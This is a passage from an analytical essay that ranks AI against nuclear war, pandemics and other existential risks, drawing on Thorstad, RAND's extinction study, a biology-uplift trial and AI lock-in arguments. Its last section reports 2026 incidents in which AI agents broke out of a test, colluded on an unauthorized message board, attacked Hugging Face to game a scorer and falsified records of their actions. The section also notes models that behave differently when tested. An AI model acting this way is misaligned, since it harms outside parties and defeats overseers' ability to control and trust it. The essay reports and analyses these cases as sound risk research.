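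Those who expect this point out that training often produces goals designers didn't intend. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another, trained to open chests, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue, but he notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave appropriate moral reasons.

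That refusal is weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do. A model can describe the right action and still act differently when it has tools and a hard task, and, as Thorstad acknowledges, a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them. AI systems' actions in tests and incidents are better evidence than their answers to such questions.

Defenders can also say that Thorstad demands too much by asking whether a wide range of agents would behave this way. The version of the argument he takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith requires only that some misaligned systems seek power and that the problem then grows until humanity loses control. A few systems might be enough if they were far more capable than everything else, but not if many equally capable AI systems helped people stop them. Thorstad's distinctions still show how much defenders have to prove beyond the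 claim that power is useful. They don't apply to MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry that people who control very capable AI might use it to seize power themselves, since humans have often tried to do that.

### One transition, perhaps soon

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that advanced AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that computing hardware for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run a system of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends would allow the number of such systems to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. If AI came to contribute as much research as all human researchers combined, and the trends continued for another year, total research effort would be 13 times as large.

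To show why this might be dangerous, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Technology would speed up more than people could, so governments would have to make hard-to-reverse decisions with little time to learn from mistakes. These decisions might concern new weapons, property in space or the rights of digital minds.

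The forecast extends current trends beyond anything yet observed, and more research effort may not bring proportionally more technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower progress where researchers need expensive or lengthy experiments, as in drug development. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), Thorstad argued that rapid self-improvement is unlikely, partly because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and because one bottleneck can hold back the whole process. Rendall and colleagues take a fast transition seriously, but they say that paper may be among the strongest criticisms. They also note that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

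History also suggests a slower pace. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, finds that technological transformations typically unfold gradually and at different times in different places. He still thinks that AI able to replace human labour in most fields would bring changes comparable to the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. A slow transition could be as important as a fast one, but societies would have more time to notice and correct mistakes, so a permanent bad outcome would be less likely.

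Karnofsky argues that people today would be in an unusual position even if the technology for settling the galaxy took another 500 or 100,000 years, because we would still be living near the start of a history that could last for billions of years. He once found this thought suspicious, since few people in history can have lived at such a decisive time. He answers that settlement looks feasible and the galaxy looks empty, so we seem to be early on any view. This supports the claim that humanity is at an early stage, but it gives no reason to think that this particular century will settle what follows.

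### Nuclear danger that returns every century

The AI transition might happen only once, whereas nuclear war could remain possible for as long as anyone knows how to build the weapons. Suppose the transition carries a single 10% chance of extinction and nuclear war carries a 1% chance in every century. Over this century alone, AI would be ten times as dangerous. The cumulative nuclear risk would slightly exceed the AI risk after 11 centuries and reach 18% after 20.

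This calculation assumes that the nuclear danger stays the same after the transition, which is doubtful. Advanced AI might help governments verify disarmament, or it might help them build weapons worse than nuclear ones. People in later centuries could also work to reduce the nuclear risk of their own time, but they couldn't redo an AI transition that had gone badly. The recurring danger therefore makes nuclear weapons very important to humanity's total prospects, but it doesn't follow that work on them this century should come first.

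AI might also be a recurring danger. People may build many generations of increasingly capable systems, and each could fail in a new way. There would then be no single transition to survive, and the contrast with nuclear weapons would largely disappear.

AI and nuclear war also affect each other. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that a rival's AI could find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would remove its ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. But even if Fearon is right, a government that feared this might strike early in a crisis. An analyst would again have to choose whether to count the deaths under nuclear war, AI or both.

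### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms build up and weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. For example, fabricated evidence might erode trust in courts and elections while automated attacks make banks and power grids less reliable. The final shock could be a war or a financial crisis, and people at the time might not blame AI.

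In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) warns that human-level AI could concentrate the world economy to an extreme degree and break democratic and egalitarian institutions. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but severe outcome, and thinks AI could also bring great abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

Doubts about rapid self-improvement and power-seeking mainly weaken the case for decisive risks. Ordinary companies and governments could still cause an accumulative catastrophe with obedient AI systems. The case for accumulative risk is weakest in claiming that the damage would be permanent, because societies have recovered from corrupt governments, financial crises and long periods of disorder. Someone who thinks AI could do lasting damage in this way has to explain why people wouldn't rebuild their institutions once the harm became obvious.

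Accumulative risk is also relevant to the objection that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now. Critics say such talk encourages investment in AI and lets technology executives dominate the policy debate. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that it caused the investment boom. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased both investment and concern about extinction. If present harms can build up into a permanent loss, some work on misinformation or surveillance also protects the long-run future. But Swoboda and colleagues mostly restrict existential risk to extinction, a definition that excludes a lasting loss of self-government.

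### How AI could make an outcome last

Regimes and values have changed in the past partly because rulers died, children disagreed with their parents and new technologies upset the balance of power. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could remove all of these causes of change and so lock in a regime or its values. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Digital systems can store a detailed statement of values, copy it exactly and compare the copies to find errors. The paper concludes that institutions run by AGI could probably pursue the same values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

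In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill describes how this might work. Decision-makers write a constitution and train an AGI to understand it and to have the goal of enforcing it. They give the AGI enough power to do so and store copies of it in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. As newer systems learn and change, the institution reloads the original AGI to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two framers of the US Constitution, and treating their interpretation of it as final.

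Other changes could have similar effects. Rulers who no longer aged could stay in power indefinitely, and people might choose the values of their descendants or make their own beliefs impossible to change. If civilization had already invented every important technology, no new invention would upset the existing order. Star systems might be so much easier to defend than to attack that their first owners could keep them forever. MacAskill isn't very confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will begin within ten years.

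Extinction is permanent whether an asteroid or an AI system causes it, but the dangers differ in how likely they are to leave survivors and in whether anything would remain that could stop them from recovering.

| Danger | Would people probably survive? | Could an agent remain that holds the bad outcome in place? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or supereruption | Yes, except perhaps after the largest impacts | No |
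| Climate change | Yes | No |
| Natural pandemic | Yes | No |
| Engineered pandemic | Probably | Only if the attackers survived and took power |
| Nuclear war | Yes | Perhaps a victorious government |
| AI takeover | Unknown | Yes, the AI system |
| AI-supported dictatorship | Yes | Yes, the rulers and their AI systems |

Replying to a forum question by Eevee (2022), *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?*, Greg Colbourn gave a common reason for expecting AI to leave fewer survivors than a pandemic. Even an engineered virus spreads fairly slowly, and the people fighting it face opponents no cleverer than they are, whereas a hostile superintelligence could foresee their countermeasures. This makes AI more dangerous only if such a system exists, has the means to act and wants people dead or powerless.

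Nuclear war comes closest to AI in the table's last column. The winner might conquer the world, but without AI its leaders would grow old and their successors would quarrel. If AI prevented that, it would be AI that made the regime permanent, even though the war brought it to power.

If a misaligned AI killed everyone, Karnofsky points out, it could still build its own technology and spread through the galaxy, so its effects might reach much further than those of an equally deadly asteroid. Greaves's point about successors implies that whether this would be worse depends partly on whether the beings the AI created had good lives.

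History gives little support for predictions of lock-in. In the 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel said that apart from the major religions, it is hard to find choices whose effects have lasted for centuries, and harder still to find any whose good or bad effects people could have predicted. A defender can answer that no earlier ruler had an immortal AI enforcer, so past failures don't test whether one could make lock-in last. But for the same reason, there is no direct evidence that it could.

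Another objection, from a reader of MacAskill's summary, is that several immortal institutions with different values might compete, and natural selection among them could change the world's values over time. Lock-in therefore seems to need a single dominant power, a lasting agreement between rivals, or an advantage for defenders large enough to prevent conquest. MacAskill gives reasons to think some of these are possible, though nobody can yet say how likely they are.

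Progress on controlling AI could reduce the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI while making a permanent dictatorship easier to build. Rulers could lock in their chosen values only if they knew how to give AI a goal that stayed fixed as it learned, and a takeover is most likely if nobody knows how to do that. Even a misaligned system could lock in its own goals only if it had a way to make its successors keep them.

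Karnofsky admits that lock-in is a weak point in his series and that he could have said more about how it might happen. He also thinks it more likely than not that humanity and its descendants will never spread through the galaxy. A regime confined to Earth could still last a very long time, but the largest estimates of what is at stake depend on settling space.

### Whether people can still steer the outcome

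Garfinkel accepts that AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and that the long-run future matters most. He objects that neither point shows that people can do anything useful about AI's long-run effects. He asks what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialization go well for people today. The change was enormous and lasting, but it's hard to think of an action that would have had a foreseeable good effect two centuries later. To have leverage in Garfinkel's sense, a person must find something that could go either way, would stay the way it went, and would have results the person can predict.

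He examined three ways in which AI might offer such leverage. AI might lead to war or social collapse, but even a fairly large war might have no effect on the distant future. A decision about AI might become permanent, but he thought truly irreversible decisions were unlikely any time soon. An accident with a very capable system might derail civilization, but the published arguments relied heavily on simple stories, such as one in which a factory owner tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. The system in these stories becomes capable before it receives its goal, whereas machine-learning researchers usually shape a system's behaviour while its abilities grow.

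MacAskill and Moorhouse offer the most direct reply, because they name decisions that people could make before AI becomes extremely capable. Democratic countries could keep data centres and chip production from ending up in one place. Governments and companies could agree to share power while no one knows who will come out ahead, since the eventual winner would have little reason to agree later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to help with some later problems, but to come too late to help with these decisions.

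Garfinkel's examples give this reply some support. He names the United States Constitution as a decision that shaped later centuries, and its framers drafted it only seven years after 1780. Designing political institutions seems to have offered more leverage over the future than the steam engine did. It doesn't follow that the rules people write for AI today will last as long or do as much good.

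It is often clearer how to reduce the other dangers. Astronomers' searches for large asteroids have cut the estimated chance of an impact this century to 1 in 120,000, a reduction of less than 0.02 percentage points. With AI, the possible reduction in risk is much larger, but it is much harder to tell whether any particular action helps. In the discussion that Eevee started, one participant advised people with policy skills to work on pandemics because it was clearer which policies would help.

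Garfinkel still thought that AI's plausible routes to long-term influence put work on it "head and shoulders above most areas", and he estimated that probably fewer than a hundred people were doing that work with the very long term in mind. But in 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he said he would want much better analysis before telling people in other promising fields to switch to AI on the grounds that it was the most important problem by a large margin.

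### The value of making one century safer

Even if people can reduce the risk, the benefit may be smaller than it seems. Thorstad shows why in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that he takes from Ord. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

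v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four times the value of one century, because humanity probably won't last long. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the expected value is 999 times that of one century.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings the value of this century, v, plus the value of the future after it, v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The expected gain is therefore

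(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, a gain of half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but to the chance of a future worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century. In this model, someone who believes that AI is very dangerous and that every later century will be equally dangerous has no reason to think that preventing extinction now is astronomically valuable.

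Pessimism about risk makes an even weaker case for reducing it if people can remove only a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20%. More optimistic assumptions don't help much while the risk stays high. If the value of each century grows in proportion to how far ahead it lies, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth still gains only half a century. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century gains about the same.

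The result changes if the high risk is temporary. Suppose that it lasts for N centuries, including this one, and then falls to a much lower level. If S is the value of the safe future that follows, the gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed v. The second covers the safe future and can be very large, because S is large when the later risk is low. The table shows the gain, in centuries of value, from a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

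| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the risk never fell, the same action would gain 0.1 centuries. Making this century safer is therefore far more valuable if the danger will soon pass. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before reaching safety, so surviving one more century makes little difference.

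Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon, because new technologies created much of the present risk and future ones may be more powerful still. He considers the hope that humanity will become wiser and more united, but argues that unity alone couldn't reduce the danger enough. A world government would have 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as India or China, which each have more than 15%. He thinks the argument requires a far larger change than that.

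Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI might end the dangerous period, for example by bringing civilization under the control of a single power that could manage every other risk. He likewise limits his criticism in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) to arguments that don't appeal to AI. This leaves a large gap in any attempt to use his result against the case for AI, because many people who think AI matters most expect it either to destroy humanity's prospects or to make them much more secure.

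The argument also doesn't require certainty that AI would bring safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the dangerous period ends after two centuries, with a later risk of 0.1% a century, and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever. The expected gain from the same 10% cut is about 1.7 centuries, 17 times the gain if the risk were certain never to fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humans either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a full billion years. The reply adds that even a constant risk might be much lower than the 0.1% a year that some economists assume. A lower constant risk would make removing a fixed amount of risk more valuable, but the gain from cutting the risk by a given fraction would still be f × v.

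If AI will eventually bring safety, preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics in the meantime is also more valuable. Under the assumptions behind the 16-century figure, removing one percentage point of this century's extinction risk is worth about eight centuries, whichever danger the risk comes from. AI differs from the other dangers because how people handle it could also determine whether the safe period ever arrives. If extinction risk would otherwise stay at 20% per century forever, raising the chance of reaching safety after two centuries by one percentage point is worth about 6.4 centuries.

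These figures assume that a century in the safe future is as good as one today. A single power strong enough to suppress every dangerous technology might also be able to suppress all its opponents. If its values were bad, the low risk of extinction would only make the bad outcome last longer.

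## Scenario studies, tests and incidents involving AI

The arguments for ranking AI first include little detail about how an AI system would carry out a catastrophe. Some researchers have tried to supply that detail by writing out the steps and checking whether each is physically possible. Others test what current systems help people do. Researchers can also study serious incidents since the summer of 2026, in which AI agents broke into the computers of outside organizations.

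### RAND's study of AI and extinction

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, considered pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI. With an engineer and a mathematician, he tested the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. RAND published the results as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Vermeer summarized them in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and didn't count a collapse of society that left survivors.

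The study covered nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberately overheating the planet). For nuclear war, the team imagined an AI that could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. They concluded that some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and even the worst fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The report found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by this route, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

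The finding on pathogens was less definite. RAND couldn't determine whether they were a likely route to extinction, and couldn't rule them out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To bring the population below 5,000, the threshold some forecasting studies use for extinction, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994%. The team thought future pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, but that many communities would isolate themselves. To cause extinction, an AI would have to reach those communities while the power stations and data centres it depended on were losing their workers.

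Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Even if AI sped up warming from carbon dioxide, people could move to places that were still habitable, near the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. RAND concluded that enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and called this "a true extinction threat". The report was unclear about what AI would add. A human government could in principle attempt the same thing, and whoever attempted it would have to hide an enormous industrial effort from international monitoring.

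RAND concluded overall that none of these routes would plausibly lead to extinction unless someone or something intended it and overcame large obstacles. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep running without human help. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development as a precaution, because people would lose its benefits. He prefers measures that would help whether or not AI is the threat, such as cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and monitoring for new diseases.

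### What the study could not cover

Critics reply that a system more capable than its analysts might use methods they can't foresee. A beginner can be confident of losing to a chess champion without predicting any of the champion's moves. In the critics' view, RAND learned little about the methods a superintelligence might find by examining three that human researchers thought of.

The chess comparison has a weakness, because a champion starts with all the pieces needed to win, while a hostile AI would have to acquire weapons, factories and robots in the physical world, where people might notice and many things take time. The criticism is also very hard to test. If unknown methods always remain possible, no study of known methods could lower anyone's estimate by much. But RAND's list is incomplete, and someone who already expects superintelligence soon has little reason to be reassured by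 it.

Another criticism is that conquerors rarely begin by killing everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after a German bombing raid on Rotterdam that killed about 1,150 people. An AI that gained control in a similar way could decide at any later time what to do with the people it ruled. It could also make them maintain its power stations and data centres, so it wouldn't need to run without human workers at first. Two of RAND's four requirements would then matter much less at the time of the takeover.

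This moves the question from how hard it is to kill everyone to how hard it is to gain control, for which there is no physical model. The critics also still have to prove that such control would be permanent. The German occupation of the Netherlands lasted five years and ended because other countries defeated Germany. A worldwide AI takeover would leave no outside power to end it, but rival AI systems or people still in control of some weapons might resist. RAND's study does not address such cases or a permanent dictatorship, so it is evidence only about extinction.

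### Nuclear war

AI could also increase the risk of nuclear war, and RAND's report describes several ways this could happen. A government might deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions. Disinformation or falsified technical data might convince leaders that they had to strike. An AI system might gain control of nuclear systems without permission if safeguards were weak.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) are also mainly concerned with nuclear weapons. They conclude that autonomous weapons ("killer robots") are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term because of their cost and the limits on production, even with the threshold for catastrophe set at only a million deaths across several regions. They find much more potential for catastrophe in the interaction between AI and nuclear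 weapons, and outline six hypothetical scenarios in which AI makes escalation more likely.

The case for worrying is that AI systems fail in unexpected ways, adversaries can attack them, and in 2023 many armed forces still lacked clear safety standards for buying or developing them. Against this, Maas and colleagues cite the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who expects most military uses to be in areas such as logistics and training, far from the battlefield. Maas and colleagues also expect slow procurement and early failures to delay more ambitious uses. None of this gives a probability of war, and there is no record of AI-assisted nuclear crises from which to calculate one.

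AI might also make nuclear war less likely. Software that compared many kinds of data might have recognized the false alarm of September 1983 before it reached Petrov. AI can also help defenders find weaknesses in the computers on which nuclear forces depend, but it can help attackers find them too. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Whether such models make nuclear systems safer depends on who uses them first and how quickly operators can repair old equipment. A better warning system could even increase the danger if officers came to trust it too much to question an alarm as Petrov did.

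The long-run effect again depends on whether humanity would recover. Suppose AI raised the chance of nuclear war this century from 10% to 12%. This would be an enormous harm in expected deaths. But if only one such war in 1,000 led to a collapse without recovery, AI would add 1 in 50,000 to existential risk by this route. If AI instead lowered the chance of war to 8%, it would reduce existential risk by the same amount. Someone who ranks AI first for the long run therefore can't rely mainly on its effect on nuclear war, unless they think recovery from such a war is quite unlikely.

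### Pandemics

Researchers have better evidence on biological risk, because they can test whether AI helps people do laboratory work. The main concern is that AI could supply skills that many groups have lacked. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argued that the difficulty of biological research had limited bioweapons more than lack of access to materials had. An AI tutor could reduce that difficulty if much of it comes from missing know-how, but written advice might help very little if it comes from skills that people learn only through practice.

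Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial to test whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave 77 participants the internet and leading models with certain safety filters turned off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

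Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and chance could easily explain the difference. The group with AI had more successes on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

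The researchers combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The lower end would mean that AI made people less successful. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 86%. This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect on novices in 2025, but the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people succeeded.

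The low success rates also weakened the main comparison. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a null result was likely even if AI had helped quite a lot.

The result is harder to apply to a real attack. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, so the study probably understates the obstacles a real attacker would face. But the models date from mid-2025, AI companies have since released more capable ones, and the participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which suggests they needed to watch someone do the work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result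 as an estimate of the worst case.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reach the more alarming conclusion that existing systems can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Their evidence is examples of model output, which show what a model can explain, whereas the trial measured what people managed to do with such explanations. The two findings are compatible if people with some training benefit more than novices. Hong and colleagues suggest they might, because experts can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. An attacker with moderate skills may therefore be a greater concern than a novice like those in the trial, but no comparable public trial has tested such people.

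AI also helps people prepare for disease. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists faster drug discovery and more efficient design of messenger RNA, the molecule used in some COVID-19 vaccines, among the benefits of combining AI with biotechnology. It considers the security risk equally severe because the same tools could reduce the skill, time and money needed to make a weapon. Defenders have the advantage of working openly and in large numbers, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people before it protects anyone.

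Timing could matter more than the balance between helpful and harmful uses. Clancy points out that faster science might give terrorists new weapons before AI provides the defences. In his economic model, as long as civilization is safe, the benefits of faster science outweigh the harms unless the new dangers raise yearly deaths by about 0.15% of the population, or some 12 million people today. If the new dangers could end civilization, whether faster science is worthwhile depends on how likely that is and how much the long-run future is worth. The model leaves out dangers from AI itself, but it shows why a tool that saves many lives on average could still be bad for the long run.

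### Climate change

AI affects climate change mostly indirectly. Training and running AI systems uses electricity, and the resulting emissions depend on how utilities generate it. Engineers can also use AI to run power grids more efficiently or to look for better battery materials. They can measure the savings in one grid or factory, but nobody can observe what global emissions would have been without AI. Apart from deliberate sabotage of the kind RAND studied, these effects give little reason to think AI will turn climate change into a threat to human survival. AI could still greatly help or harm people living with the warming.

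### Policy with incomplete evidence

Governments have to make decisions while this kind of evidence is still arriving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, finds that some risks of AI have already caused documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. AI Governance Tracker's summary of the report, which has the same title, lists fraud, scams and blackmail among the established harms. These can ruin lives, but they don't threaten humanity's future unless they contribute to the kind of gradual breakdown that Kasirzadeh describes.

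The report calls the governments' problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may lock them into measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may mean the harm comes first. The Hong trial, for example, took eight weeks to run and about six months more to publish, and by then the companies had replaced the models it tested.

In a summary also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Fattahi (2026) reports that some models have learned to tell safety tests from ordinary use. Such a model might behave well in a test and badly elsewhere, so a good result in a prompt test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. He also reports that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. That figure doesn't measure how likely anyone is to misuse one or how many people would die as a result.

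### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) could exploit software flaws. Hundreds of the agents left the bounds of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 21 July OpenAI announced that it was working with Hugging Face on the incident (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*).

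The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a figure OpenAI accepted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

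The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR, which had access to the agents' recorded reasoning, later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Agents joined the attack even though they noted in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also falsified parts of the record of their actions, though METR saw this only on a small scale.

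Other incidents suggest the problem was wider than one faulty test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured security tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. If many other models, including ones anyone can download, soon reach similar abilities, as OpenAI expects, better security at a few companies won't be enough.

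METR acknowledges limits to its findings. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and depended on the company for its data. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report, though METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to the conclusions. The investigators had so much text to analyze that they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR also kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its main claims.

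The incidents weaken Thorstad's reply that many examples of AI systems pursuing unintended goals involve very simple systems. These agents were among the most capable in the world, and they cooperated in large numbers on something their developer hadn't authorized. They sought access to other computers because it was useful for their goal, much as instrumental convergence predicts. But their goal was a passing score, and METR reports no attempt to gain lasting power over people, so Thorstad's distinction between seeking some power and seeking enough to disempower humanity still applies.

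RAND's four requirements give another way to judge how serious the incidents were. The agents showed some ability to deceive, and they broke into real computer systems. They didn't aim to cause human extinction, and METR didn't report that they controlled weapons or factories. They also ran on OpenAI's hardware, and most of the activity died down after many of their runs ended. To survive a conflict with people, an AI system would need computers, electricity and repairs that people couldn't cut off.

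People who find the incident more alarming worry that similar agents inside an AI company could keep a hidden operation running, interfere with the systems meant to detect it, and so influence the training of later models. The company might then hand over more of its work to those models, and governments might come to depend on them. Each step is possible, and the July agents came closer to the first than many people had expected. The later steps require people to keep delegating important work for a long time, either without noticing the problem or without acting on it. The incident offers little evidence about how likely that is.

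### Comparison with nuclear near misses

The 2026 incidents, like the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 1983 false alarm, are limited evidence about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because nobody knows how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. Suppose a permanent loss of control required four independent safeguards to fail, and incidents had shown that two of them each failed half the time. Those incidents would be equally consistent with the other two each failing one time in ten, in which case one attempt in 400 would succeed, or one time in 1,000, in which case one in four million would.

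The safeguards may not be independent, either. An agent that could defeat two of them might be capable enough to defeat the rest, which would make the true risk much higher than the product of the individual probabilities. Similarly, tension in a nuclear crisis can make a false alarm more believable and also make leaders quicker to respond.

A run of near misses without a disaster gives only limited reassurance. If 20 nuclear crises passed without war, and each had the same independent chance of leading to one, the 10% test used earlier for natural extinction would rule out only chances above 11% per crisis. With three AI incidents, it would rule out only chances above 54% per incident. Nobody knows the real number of AI incidents, because companies may miss some and choose not to disclose others. The incidents so far also involved systems much weaker than the ones people fear most, so even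 a long record of harmless incidents might not apply to later models.

If Soviet leaders had believed the 1983 warning and launched their missiles, a nuclear war would almost certainly have followed. No one can be as confident about what would have happened if the July attack had continued. It might have ended with more stolen data and expensive repairs. The AI incidents are therefore weaker evidence of a narrowly avoided catastrophe than the nuclear near misses are. They more strongly support the conclusion that developers don't yet reliably control their own systems.

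Investigators of an AI incident can read much of what the agents wrote as they worked. They can also put the same model back into a similar situation and change one condition at a time, which historians can't do with the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether an agent would have done something worse under different circumstances and whether particular training caused the behaviour. Researchers could use repeated trials to measure how often some of the early steps towards a loss of control occur, although a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Trials would be much less useful for estimating whether people could regain control, because nobody could safely run that experiment at full scale.

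## What experts and forecasters estimate

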